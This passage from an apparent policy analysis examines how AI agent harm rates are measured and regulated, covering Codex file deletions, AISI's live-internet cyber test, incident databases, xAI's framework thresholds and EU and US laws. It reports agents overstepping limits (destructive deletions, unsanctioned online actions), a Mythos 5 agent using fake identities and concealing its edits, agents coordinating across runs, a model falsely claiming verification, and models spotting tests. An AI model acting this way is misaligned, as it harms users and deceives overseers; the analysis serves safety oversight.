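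Some users may not have chosen to give Codex full access, though several commenters on Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) blamed users for giving an agent so much access. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, says that OpenAI has closed off a way of triggering full-access mode unintentionally and that Codex now checks the target of every deletion command before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables and gave the models further safety training. If these measures work, the incident rate in deployment has changed since July, and a forecast made for the original product can't be checked against data from the repaired one.

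The episode gives limited support to the direction of OpenAI's warning that Sol would overstep more often. Within days, the company was investigating deletions that it traced to a specific mistake by the model. But any new flagship model attracts many users and much attention at once, so reports would probably have risen even if Sol was no more destructive than the last model. A similar problem had also been reported before. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person says that Codex began deleting the whole C: drive while running GPT-5.4. Nobody has verified that account, but a researcher would have to count such cases to show that deletions became more common.

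We can't tell from this episode how often Sol deletes files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, but gives no number of deletions or sessions. Counting public reports wouldn't give the number of deletions either, because, as one Slashdot commenter pointed out, most people who lose files won't post about it, and some employers wouldn't let them.

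These unknowns leave a very wide range of possible deletion rates. For example, if ten deletions became public, half of the affected users posted about them, and people ran 10 million full-access sessions, the rate would be 2 deletions per million sessions. With the same ten public reports, if only one in a hundred affected users posted and people ran 1 million full-access sessions, the rate would be 1,000 per million.

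The reports of deletions can't confirm or refute the simulated rates. In OpenAI's later replay of internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol in 0.135 percent of tasks. A handful of reported deletions is consistent with that rate, but also with one ten times lower or higher, because many flagged actions delete nothing and many deletions go unreported.

Confirming even the direction of the change would take a lot of data. If Sol deleted files 50 percent more often than GPT-5.5, and people used both models equally, researchers would need about 80 deletions by GPT-5.5 and 120 by Sol to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at 95 percent confidence. OpenAI may be able to collect that many cases from its own records, but outsiders can't collect them from social media.

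### AISI's runs on the live internet

In late July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives both the number of runs in which this happened and the total. AISI ran a challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

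In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. AISI reviewed every run with automated scans and expert analysis, so this count is probably more complete than one based only on alerts. The figures for each model follow from the totals and from AISI's statement that both of Sol's actions happened in one run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
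|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. The 8.2 percent is therefore a rate of attempts, not of harmful outcomes. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that their failure depended on human vigilance.

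The figure is also less precise than it looks, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used them, so one agent's behaviour made similar behaviour in other runs more likely. AISI says the 19 cases came mainly from a single sustained line of activity, so the evidence is closer to a few independent events than to ten. Even if the runs had been independent, 9 out of 43 would give a 95 percent range of about 10 to 36 percent for Mythos 5.

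The conditions probably raised the rate. The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI also hadn't prohibited the agents from using social engineering or acting against outsiders online. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

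The denominator is also a problem because AISI published it after finding the incident, and all 122 runs come from the evaluation in which the agents misbehaved. If AISI had also run 1,000 comparable tests with open internet access and found no such behaviour, the combined rate would be about 0.9 percent. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for cases it may have missed, which could raise both the number of incidents and the number of runs.

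GPT-5.6 Sol is a rare case where a simulated rate can be compared with one from the live internet. Sol reportedly completed a supply-chain attack in 6.3 percent of runs in AISI's later simulation, and it took unsanctioned action in one of 35 runs (2.9 percent) in the live test. The apparent agreement between these rates is very weak evidence that the simulation is calibrated. With only one such run in the live test, the true live rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 15 percent. The rates also measure different things, since the simulated rate includes only completed attacks and the live rate includes attempts of several kinds.

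### Incident counts without exposure

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the AISI case as part of "a growing string of disclosures". A longer list may mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, or that companies are running more tests, giving agents more access or searching old transcripts more carefully. OpenAI (2026) presents the Hugging Face breach as one incident, but it occurred during evaluations of several models and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so a researcher could instead count it once per model or once per compromised system.

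Anthropic's figure of three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity runs does not show how many runs gave the agent a route to the internet, without which it cannot break into an outside organisation. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.3 percent instead of 0.002 percent. Comparing Anthropic's overall rate with AISI's 8.2 percent, which is nearly 4,000 times as high, is close to meaningless. AISI counted failed attempts in a single test with open internet access, while Anthropic's rate is three incidents divided by all 141,006 runs.

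Public incident databases have a similar limitation. The AI Incident Database entry on Shumer's files lists a date, the parties and four reports, but no usage figure. The reports are articles about the same episode, so their number reflects press attention. The database has a separate entry for Lemos, whereas the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers the deletions reported by several developers in one entry. Counting entries would therefore give different totals from the two databases for the same week.

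Press reports can't settle which company's agents are safer either, because users have reported similar losses with Anthropic's models. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer's agent deleting 48,218 live files in less than two minutes, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another case. Users have also continued to report losses with OpenAI's later models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in damage, though this is one user's unverified account. If one company's agents had 20 reported deletions in 10 million sessions and another's had 5 in 1 million, the second company would have the higher rate despite having fewer reports.

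Assigning an incident to a model can be difficult. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable to write a script to clean up after his agents. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched the session to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the test that deleted his files. Depending on its rules, a database could assign this loss to the model that wrote the script, the model that ran it, or the software that switched between them.

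To check test rates against incidents, researchers would need, for several models, the test rate, the number of sessions in each permission mode, and a count of losses that doesn't depend on who posts about them. A legal duty to report serious incidents could improve the count, but developers would still have to publish the number of sessions.

Incident reports are more useful for deciding what to test. In the Shumer, Guillemot and Reddit cases, the agent tried to clear temporary material but deleted real files because a variable or a folder link pointed somewhere else. Guillemot's script correctly flagged his home directory as unsafe to delete, but its cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory anyway. The Reddit user's test folder contained 614 links to live files, and the agent followed them. Testers could build this hazard into a sandbox and run it alongside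 a harmless control, as Wang and colleagues did with earlier accidents. The resulting rate would still apply only when the hazard is present, but it would measure a mistake that agents are known to make in real use.

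## Numeric thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies catastrophic risks and decides whether they are low enough to release a model. Few frameworks state how high the harm rates in the developer's system cards may go. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went furthest by making limits on two test rates a condition of release in August 2025, but it had dropped both by the end of June 2026. Neither rate concerned prompt injection or destructive actions.

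### xAI's limits, version by version

xAI started with placeholders. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, from February 2025, lists six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, each with a limit of "X%" and an example figure. On four of the six, existing models already scored above the example. The suggested limit on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, was 30 percent, when the best model scored 35 percent. As limits on raw ability, these figures would have ruled out models already in use. They make more sense as limits on what a model will reveal with its safeguards on.

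For loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, xAI suggested a lying rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of honesty. It also suggested limits on four measures of the model's values, such as how strongly its preferences favour gaining power.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, replaced these examples with two firm "risk acceptance criteria", which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a risk is low enough to release a model. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both numbers, and in April 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still refers to the 2025 framework.

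| Version | Restricted questions answered | Lies on MASK | Other test limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | none | "X%", for example below 50% | placeholders for six capability tests and four measures of values |
| August 2025 | below 1 in 20 | below 1 in 2 | none |
| December 2025 | below 1 in 20 | below 1 in 2 | none |
| June 2026 | none | none | none |

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, doesn't mention MASK at all. xAI says it applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin to every risk and reviews "risk tiers" for each category, but it states neither the criteria nor the tiers. The final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

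xAI promises in the same document to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk it identifies. Yet it says that for particular loss-of-control scenarios "it is difficult to directly predict the occurrence probabilities". The two statements are compatible if the estimates are rough, but xAI doesn't say how much error it would tolerate before calling a risk acceptable.

xAI doesn't explain in the new framework why it dropped the numbers. Much of the new vocabulary comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the change may be partly a rewrite for European regulators. The company may also have decided that its two tests were poor guides to severe risk, which would be a defensible reason. Stelling and colleagues, who compared xAI's draft with the August 2025 version, point out that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when a company gives no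 reasons for a change.

### The limit on restricted questions

xAI built the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an internal benchmark, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test. It also didn't say whether the limit applied to users who try jailbreaks. This makes a large difference, because a determined user can keep rephrasing a question. If each version had an independent 4 percent chance of getting an answer, a model that met the limit would still give one within 20 attempts 56 percent of the time.

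xAI's limit of less than 1 in 20 applies to the model's answers to restricted biology and chemistry requests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports that the model answered 7 percent of harmful requests with thinking on and 5 percent with it off. Neither figure is below 1 in 20, but this doesn't show a breach, because that test used requests that break xAI's usage policy in general. With thinking on, adding a jailbreak reduced the rate from 7 to 2 percent, which suggests that the jailbreaks were weak. The model also complied with 14 percent of the requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful tasks for agents, for which xAI had set no limit.

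### What MASK measures

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made so that someone else will accept it as true. "Belief" here means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive.

Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 percent in 2020. The testers put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer. A hypothetical prompt might ask it to draft a speech for a politician who claims to have almost abolished poverty. The testers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. A second model reads the responses and records which answer each one commits to. If the answer under pressure differs from the neutral one, the case counts as a lie.

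If the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, the case doesn't count as a lie but stays in the denominator. A model that lies in 45 percent of cases, evades in 40 percent and tells the truth in 15 percent would therefore have met xAI's limit, although it lies three times as often as it tells the truth.

The limit was lenient even by the standards of early 2025. Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for xAI's own Grok 2. Only Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 lied in more than half of cases.

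For a model close to the limit, the scoring method could decide the result. With 1,500 cases, chance alone moves a rate near 50 percent by about 2.5 points in either direction. The judge model adds more uncertainty. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the judge's in 86.4 percent of them. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, a model with a measured rate of 45 percent could be lying in as many as about 59 percent of cases or as few as 31 percent.

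### MASK as a release criterion

Passing MASK, an honesty benchmark, is weak evidence about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to produce disinformation. A model that writes a false press release on request is dishonest, but it is doing what its user wants. In the most feared loss-of-control scenarios, a model secretly pursues its own aims. Such a model would have good reason to answer honestly in a test, because passing would lead people to trust it and use it more widely.

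xAI acknowledged part of this problem in both 2025 frameworks, where it warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Ren and colleagues tried to make their cases realistic by having people write them and by avoiding stock names such as "John Doe". But newer models are good at spotting tests. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the transcripts from conventional tests when asked.

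Dishonesty does matter for control, however, because people who supervise an agent depend partly on its own reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, falsely claimed to have verified an equation. A model that readily says what it believes to be false is harder to supervise. This is a reason to measure honesty, but it doesn't show that 50 percent is the right limit, or that a model at 49 percent is safe to release. Stelling and colleagues make a similar criticism of both of xAI's numbers, which xAI never connected to a model of how harm would occur.

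The best argument for the MASK limit is that outsiders could check it. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of the cases, so anyone with access to a Grok model could run them and compare the result with xAI's promise. They kept the other 500 private to detect whether a company had trained its models on the public cases to get a better score.

About a week after publishing the August framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for coding agents. Its model card lists a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, which is above the framework's limit. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That may be reasonable, but the framework made no exception for coding models. xAI still released the model, but because the limit was published, outsiders could see that the company had departed from its own rule. Under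 the 2026 framework, they would have no published number to compare the same result with.

xAI has continued to report the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, has a section on "MASK-Rectified", apparently a revised version. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a revision dated 17 August corrects the MASK results, five days after the card's original date. If the old limit had still applied, a correction of this kind could in principle have turned a pass into a failure after release. A company that uses a test score as a release condition therefore also needs a rule for what happens when the score changes.

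### The other developers

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers, mostly in their 2025 versions, against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 percent and xAI with 13 percent.

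No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. In its 2025 frameworks, xAI likewise described the size of the events it wanted to prevent but not how likely an event it would tolerate.

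The percentages depend on what the scorers think a good framework should contain. Stelling and her co-authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and their criteria follow a risk management proposal it had already published. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Another group might rank the companies differently. The lack of accepted probabilities doesn't depend on the scoring, because anyone can check it in the documents.

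In the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, the companies mostly defined their limits in words, as levels of capability. OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, while Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". For one of its levels, Anthropic requires safeguards that make attackers "highly unlikely" to get consistent help towards a catastrophe. An outsider cannot tell from any of these phrases what test result would count as a failure.

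A few exceptions are numeric. OpenAI sets one threshold at a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind once gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, but removed the figure in the third version of its framework. Both numbers concern the speed of AI research, and neither limits how often a model may do harm. Google DeepMind declined to set any acceptance criteria for misalignment, which is closer to the misbehaviour that agent tests look for, because it considered its capability levels exploratory.

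Stelling and colleagues conclude that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. They treat xAI's limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions as a sign of risk, with "no deployment" as the required response, although it looks very much like a safeguard threshold. They do so partly because xAI didn't say whether it would measure the rate before or after adding safeguards. Even if the limit counts as a safeguard threshold, it applies to answers to dangerous questions, not to agents' actions.

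Some companies also allow themselves to judge risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If several companies follow this rule, one company's lower standard can become a reason for the others to lower theirs, even though the rule may be fair to each company individually. A company with a fixed numeric threshold would have to change the number openly to lower its standard.

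These frameworks can also change quickly. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic published the third version of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, unlike xAI in 2026.

The frameworks lack limits on agent harm rates partly because the companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes. A deleted home directory falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Readers of a system card therefore have no published limit to compare with most of its figures for agents. They can see how often browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded with and without safeguards, but not what rate would have led Anthropic to delay the release.

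### Deriving limits from a risk tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI proposal, starts from the harm that society will accept and works back to test scores. The developer first states a risk tolerance, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, it can set a maximum probability for a described event, such as a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as in American aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

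The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work, such as how often jailbreaks succeed. As in the if-then rules described earlier, if the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level. The tolerance and the level of one indicator determine the required level of the other. A developer that can't reach the required level of protection must pause development until it can.

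In an example that Campos and colleagues describe as fictional, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench requires a specified level of security against theft. This is meant to keep the annual risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 percent. They add in a footnote that establishing such links between capabilities and risks "remains challenging".

A simpler invented case shows why. Suppose a company decides that its coding agent may cause at most 10 serious data losses a year, and expects people to run 50 million sessions. Its risk indicator is the test rate for destructive actions, and its control indicator is the share of those actions that a reviewer blocks. If every unblocked action causes one loss, then

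expected losses = sessions × test rate × conversion factor × (1 − share blocked)

The conversion factor is the number of destructive actions per real session divided by the test rate. It allows for how rarely real work creates the hazards in the test, and for any difference in how the agent behaves when it meets them. Rearranging the formula gives the protection that the company needs:

share blocked ≥ 1 − accepted losses / (sessions × test rate × conversion factor)

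Suppose the new model has a test rate of 2 percent. The required protection then depends entirely on the conversion factor.

| Conversion factor | Destructive actions per year | Share the reviewer must block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The same test result can therefore mean that the company needs no reviewer or one that almost never fails. A company that doesn't know the conversion factor can still set a limit of 2 percent, and outsiders can check whether the company meets it, but nobody can tell whether the limit keeps losses below 10 a year. xAI's limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 had this weakness.

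An approximate factor is enough. If the company knew from earlier models that it was 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of two, the company would need to block between 80 and 95 percent of the actions, and could choose 95 to be safe. Williams and colleagues converted most of the test rates they tried for ChatGPT into deployment rates with about that accuracy. Nobody has published a similar conversion for destructive actions by agents.

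If the model makes no mistakes in 200 trials, the company should put the upper confidence limit on the test rate into the formula instead of the observed zero. With zero, the formula would give a required protection of zero, whatever the conversion factor. But the true test rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With a conversion factor of 1 in 10,000, the company could then face 75 destructive actions a year and would have to block about 87 percent of them.

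A company can't learn from experience how test scores translate into the risk of a catastrophe. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an event has no more than a 1 percent chance of happening each year would take about 300 years without one. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts instead. A panel might choose the hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. This would tie the test score to a stated increase in real-world risk, but the link would rest on the panel's judgement rather than on observed outcomes.

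Data losses and hijacked sessions are much more common than catastrophes, so the method should be easier to apply to them. A developer with tens of millions of sessions could count the losses for one model, calculate the factor and test it on the next model. The frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored deal with catastrophes, for which this check is hardest.

Campos and colleagues also suggest setting some limits on what happens after release, such as the number of real cybersecurity incidents a model causes. For example, a company could promise to withdraw its agent's full-access mode if confirmed data losses exceeded one per million sessions. The company wouldn't need a conversion factor, because it would be measuring the harm itself. But it would need a nearly complete count of the losses, and it could act only after some users had lost data.

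## Numbers in codes of practice and laws

Regulators could set the limits on agent harm that developers leave out of their frameworks, but the EU, California and New York haven't limited how often an agent may misbehave. The many numbers in their rules measure computing power, company revenue, the size of a disaster or the time allowed for reporting one.

### Risk tiers in the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can show how they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

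Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. A hidden instruction that hijacks thousands of agents reading the same page might qualify as one of these other risks, but a coding agent that deletes one user's files probably would not.

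For each risk, the company describes scenarios, models the pathways to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with the acceptance criteria already in its safety framework. The company may release the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If it doesn't, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and assess the risks again.

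For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company defines the tiers itself and must base them on what the model can do, but it may also include the model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. A tier could therefore include a harm rate. For example, a company could define a tier as the ability to run a long cyberattack combined with unauthorised actions in more than 1 percent of test runs. But the code doesn't require such a rate or suggest a value for one.

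CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that they can't relax the standard when a release is due. A company can still revise its framework between releases, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders may therefore never see the tiers. The xAI framework, which adopted the term, also leaves them out.

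### Estimating the probability of harm

The code requires companies to estimate the probability of harm, but the estimate need not be a number. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of an acceptable estimate: a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. A company can therefore meet the requirement by writing "moderate", although nobody could later show that this estimate was off by a factor of ten.

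The suggested evidence includes incident databases, expert panels, forecasts, model evaluations and monitoring after release. An invented example shows how a company could combine these sources for prompt injection. Suppose its agents will read 200 million web pages next year, and monitoring suggests that between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million contains a serious attack. The agents will then meet 20 to 200 attacks. If 1 percent succeed, as in the company's tests, there will be 0.2 to 2 hijacks, and if experts think that one hijack in ten would expose a large customer database, the expected number of such leaks is 0.02 to 0.2. For independent events with an expected number λ, the chance of at least one is

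1 − e^(−λ)

which gives about 2 to 18 percent for the year. The company could put this range in its risk matrix next to the likely damage.

In this calculation, only the 1 percent would come from the system card. The range reflects only uncertainty about how common attacks are. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the success rate and the experts' figure could also be wrong. If hijacks come in clusters, a year with no leaks and a year with several both become more likely, even if the expected number of leaks stays the same.

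The code comes closest to requiring calibration where it says evaluations must have "external validity". Samwald and colleagues define this as being "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for behaviour outside the test. A company may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. The company doesn't have to compare a predicted rate with one it later observed, or keep the error below any stated size. It could therefore list every difference between its sandbox and its customers' computers without knowing whether its harm rate was ten times too high.

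When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, the code requires a safety margin for the uncertainty of its assessment. Past errors could affect the size of that margin, because the code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what to consider. OpenAI has such a record for ChatGPT, and a twofold margin would have been too small for five of its 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. No developer has published a comparable record for agents, so the size of their margin would be largely a guess.

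A company must also keep monitoring a model after release. It must update its report to the AI Office if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must usually send an update at least every six months. These duties could produce the data needed to check a forecast, but the code doesn't require the company to do so.

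In one case, the code lets companies use test scores as purely relative measures. A company can skip the independent external evaluation if its new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model it has already assessed, and the company has no other reason to expect greater risk. The comparison doesn't need calibrated scores, but it assumes the older model's risk was acceptable, which the scores alone can't establish.

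### Incident reports

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only after a week, so a five-day deadline would have started then.

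The code doesn't define how much damage makes harm to property "serious". A company could reasonably decide that one programmer's lost home directory isn't serious, and its reports would then omit most of the deletions that users complain about. If another company reported such cases, its agent would appear more dangerous.

A report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the cause. It must also describe any related patterns that the company found in its monitoring, which may include totals for near misses. The report doesn't have to give the number of sessions, so the AI Office can't calculate an incident frequency from the reports alone.

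California and New York also require companies to report incidents. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's new law on advanced models takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to do so, compared with 15 days in California. The insurance publisher IRMI lists what a New York report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The last item would help researchers separate accidents in a company's own tests from those that affect customers. These reports don't have to include a count of sessions either.

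### What the Commission has asked for

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

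According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, adds that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

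The Commission soon asked about specific incidents involving agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, says the AI Office wrote to the two companies about the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, both of which began in the companies' own tests.

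None of these accounts mentions a maximum harm rate, and the code sets none for the AI Office to enforce. The office can instead check whether a company followed its own criteria and whether its reasons for accepting a risk are sound. It may already have many of the underlying harm rates, because signatories must send it all evaluation results relevant to a systemic risk, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

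The Commission could also produce its own rates. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site heise, says the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. A regulator would not share the developer's commercial interest in a low figure, and using the same test for every company would make comparisons fairer. The rates would still measure behaviour in a test rather than the frequency of incidents.

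A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without a published limit, a company can't know in advance what test result would lead to such a step.

### Numbers in the statutes

The numbers in the statutes mostly decide which models, companies and disasters the rules cover.

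| Number | Law | What it measures | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | Computation used in training | Which models have systemic-risk duties |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | Computation used in training | Which models count as frontier models |
| $500 million a year | SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer's revenue | Which developers have additional duties |
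| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Size of harm | Which risks count as catastrophic |

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that the EU's training-compute threshold covered all the frontier models of the time and may change. California's threshold is ten times higher and, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, includes computation used for later fine-tuning. Neither threshold depends on how people use the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's training computation is the same whether a user runs it in a sandbox or gives it full access to a computer, but the possible damage is very different.

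The revenue limit also does not depend on how often a developer's agents cause harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York replaced its compute-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million revenue limit. A small company whose agent often destroys data could therefore have fewer duties than a large one whose agent almost never does. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

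Only the definition of a catastrophe mentions harm. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm above the limits in the table. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for the RAISE Act. The definition quantifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so one company could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance per year as "material" and another could require 1 in 100.

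According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of several listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum summarizes these as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and escaping the control of its developer or user. Ordinary accidents with agents would rarely qualify, even if they were very common. If 10 million people each lost work worth $200 in separate deletions, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit.

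The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. As in the EU, the companies choose the thresholds themselves. California's SB 53 also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. A company could include a harm rate in such a summary as evidence, but it would have to decide what the rate implied about a catastrophe.

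### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether regulators or companies should limit the probability of harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. For example, a rule might prohibit releasing a model if doing so would raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is instead an ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, that triggers extra safeguards when a model has it.

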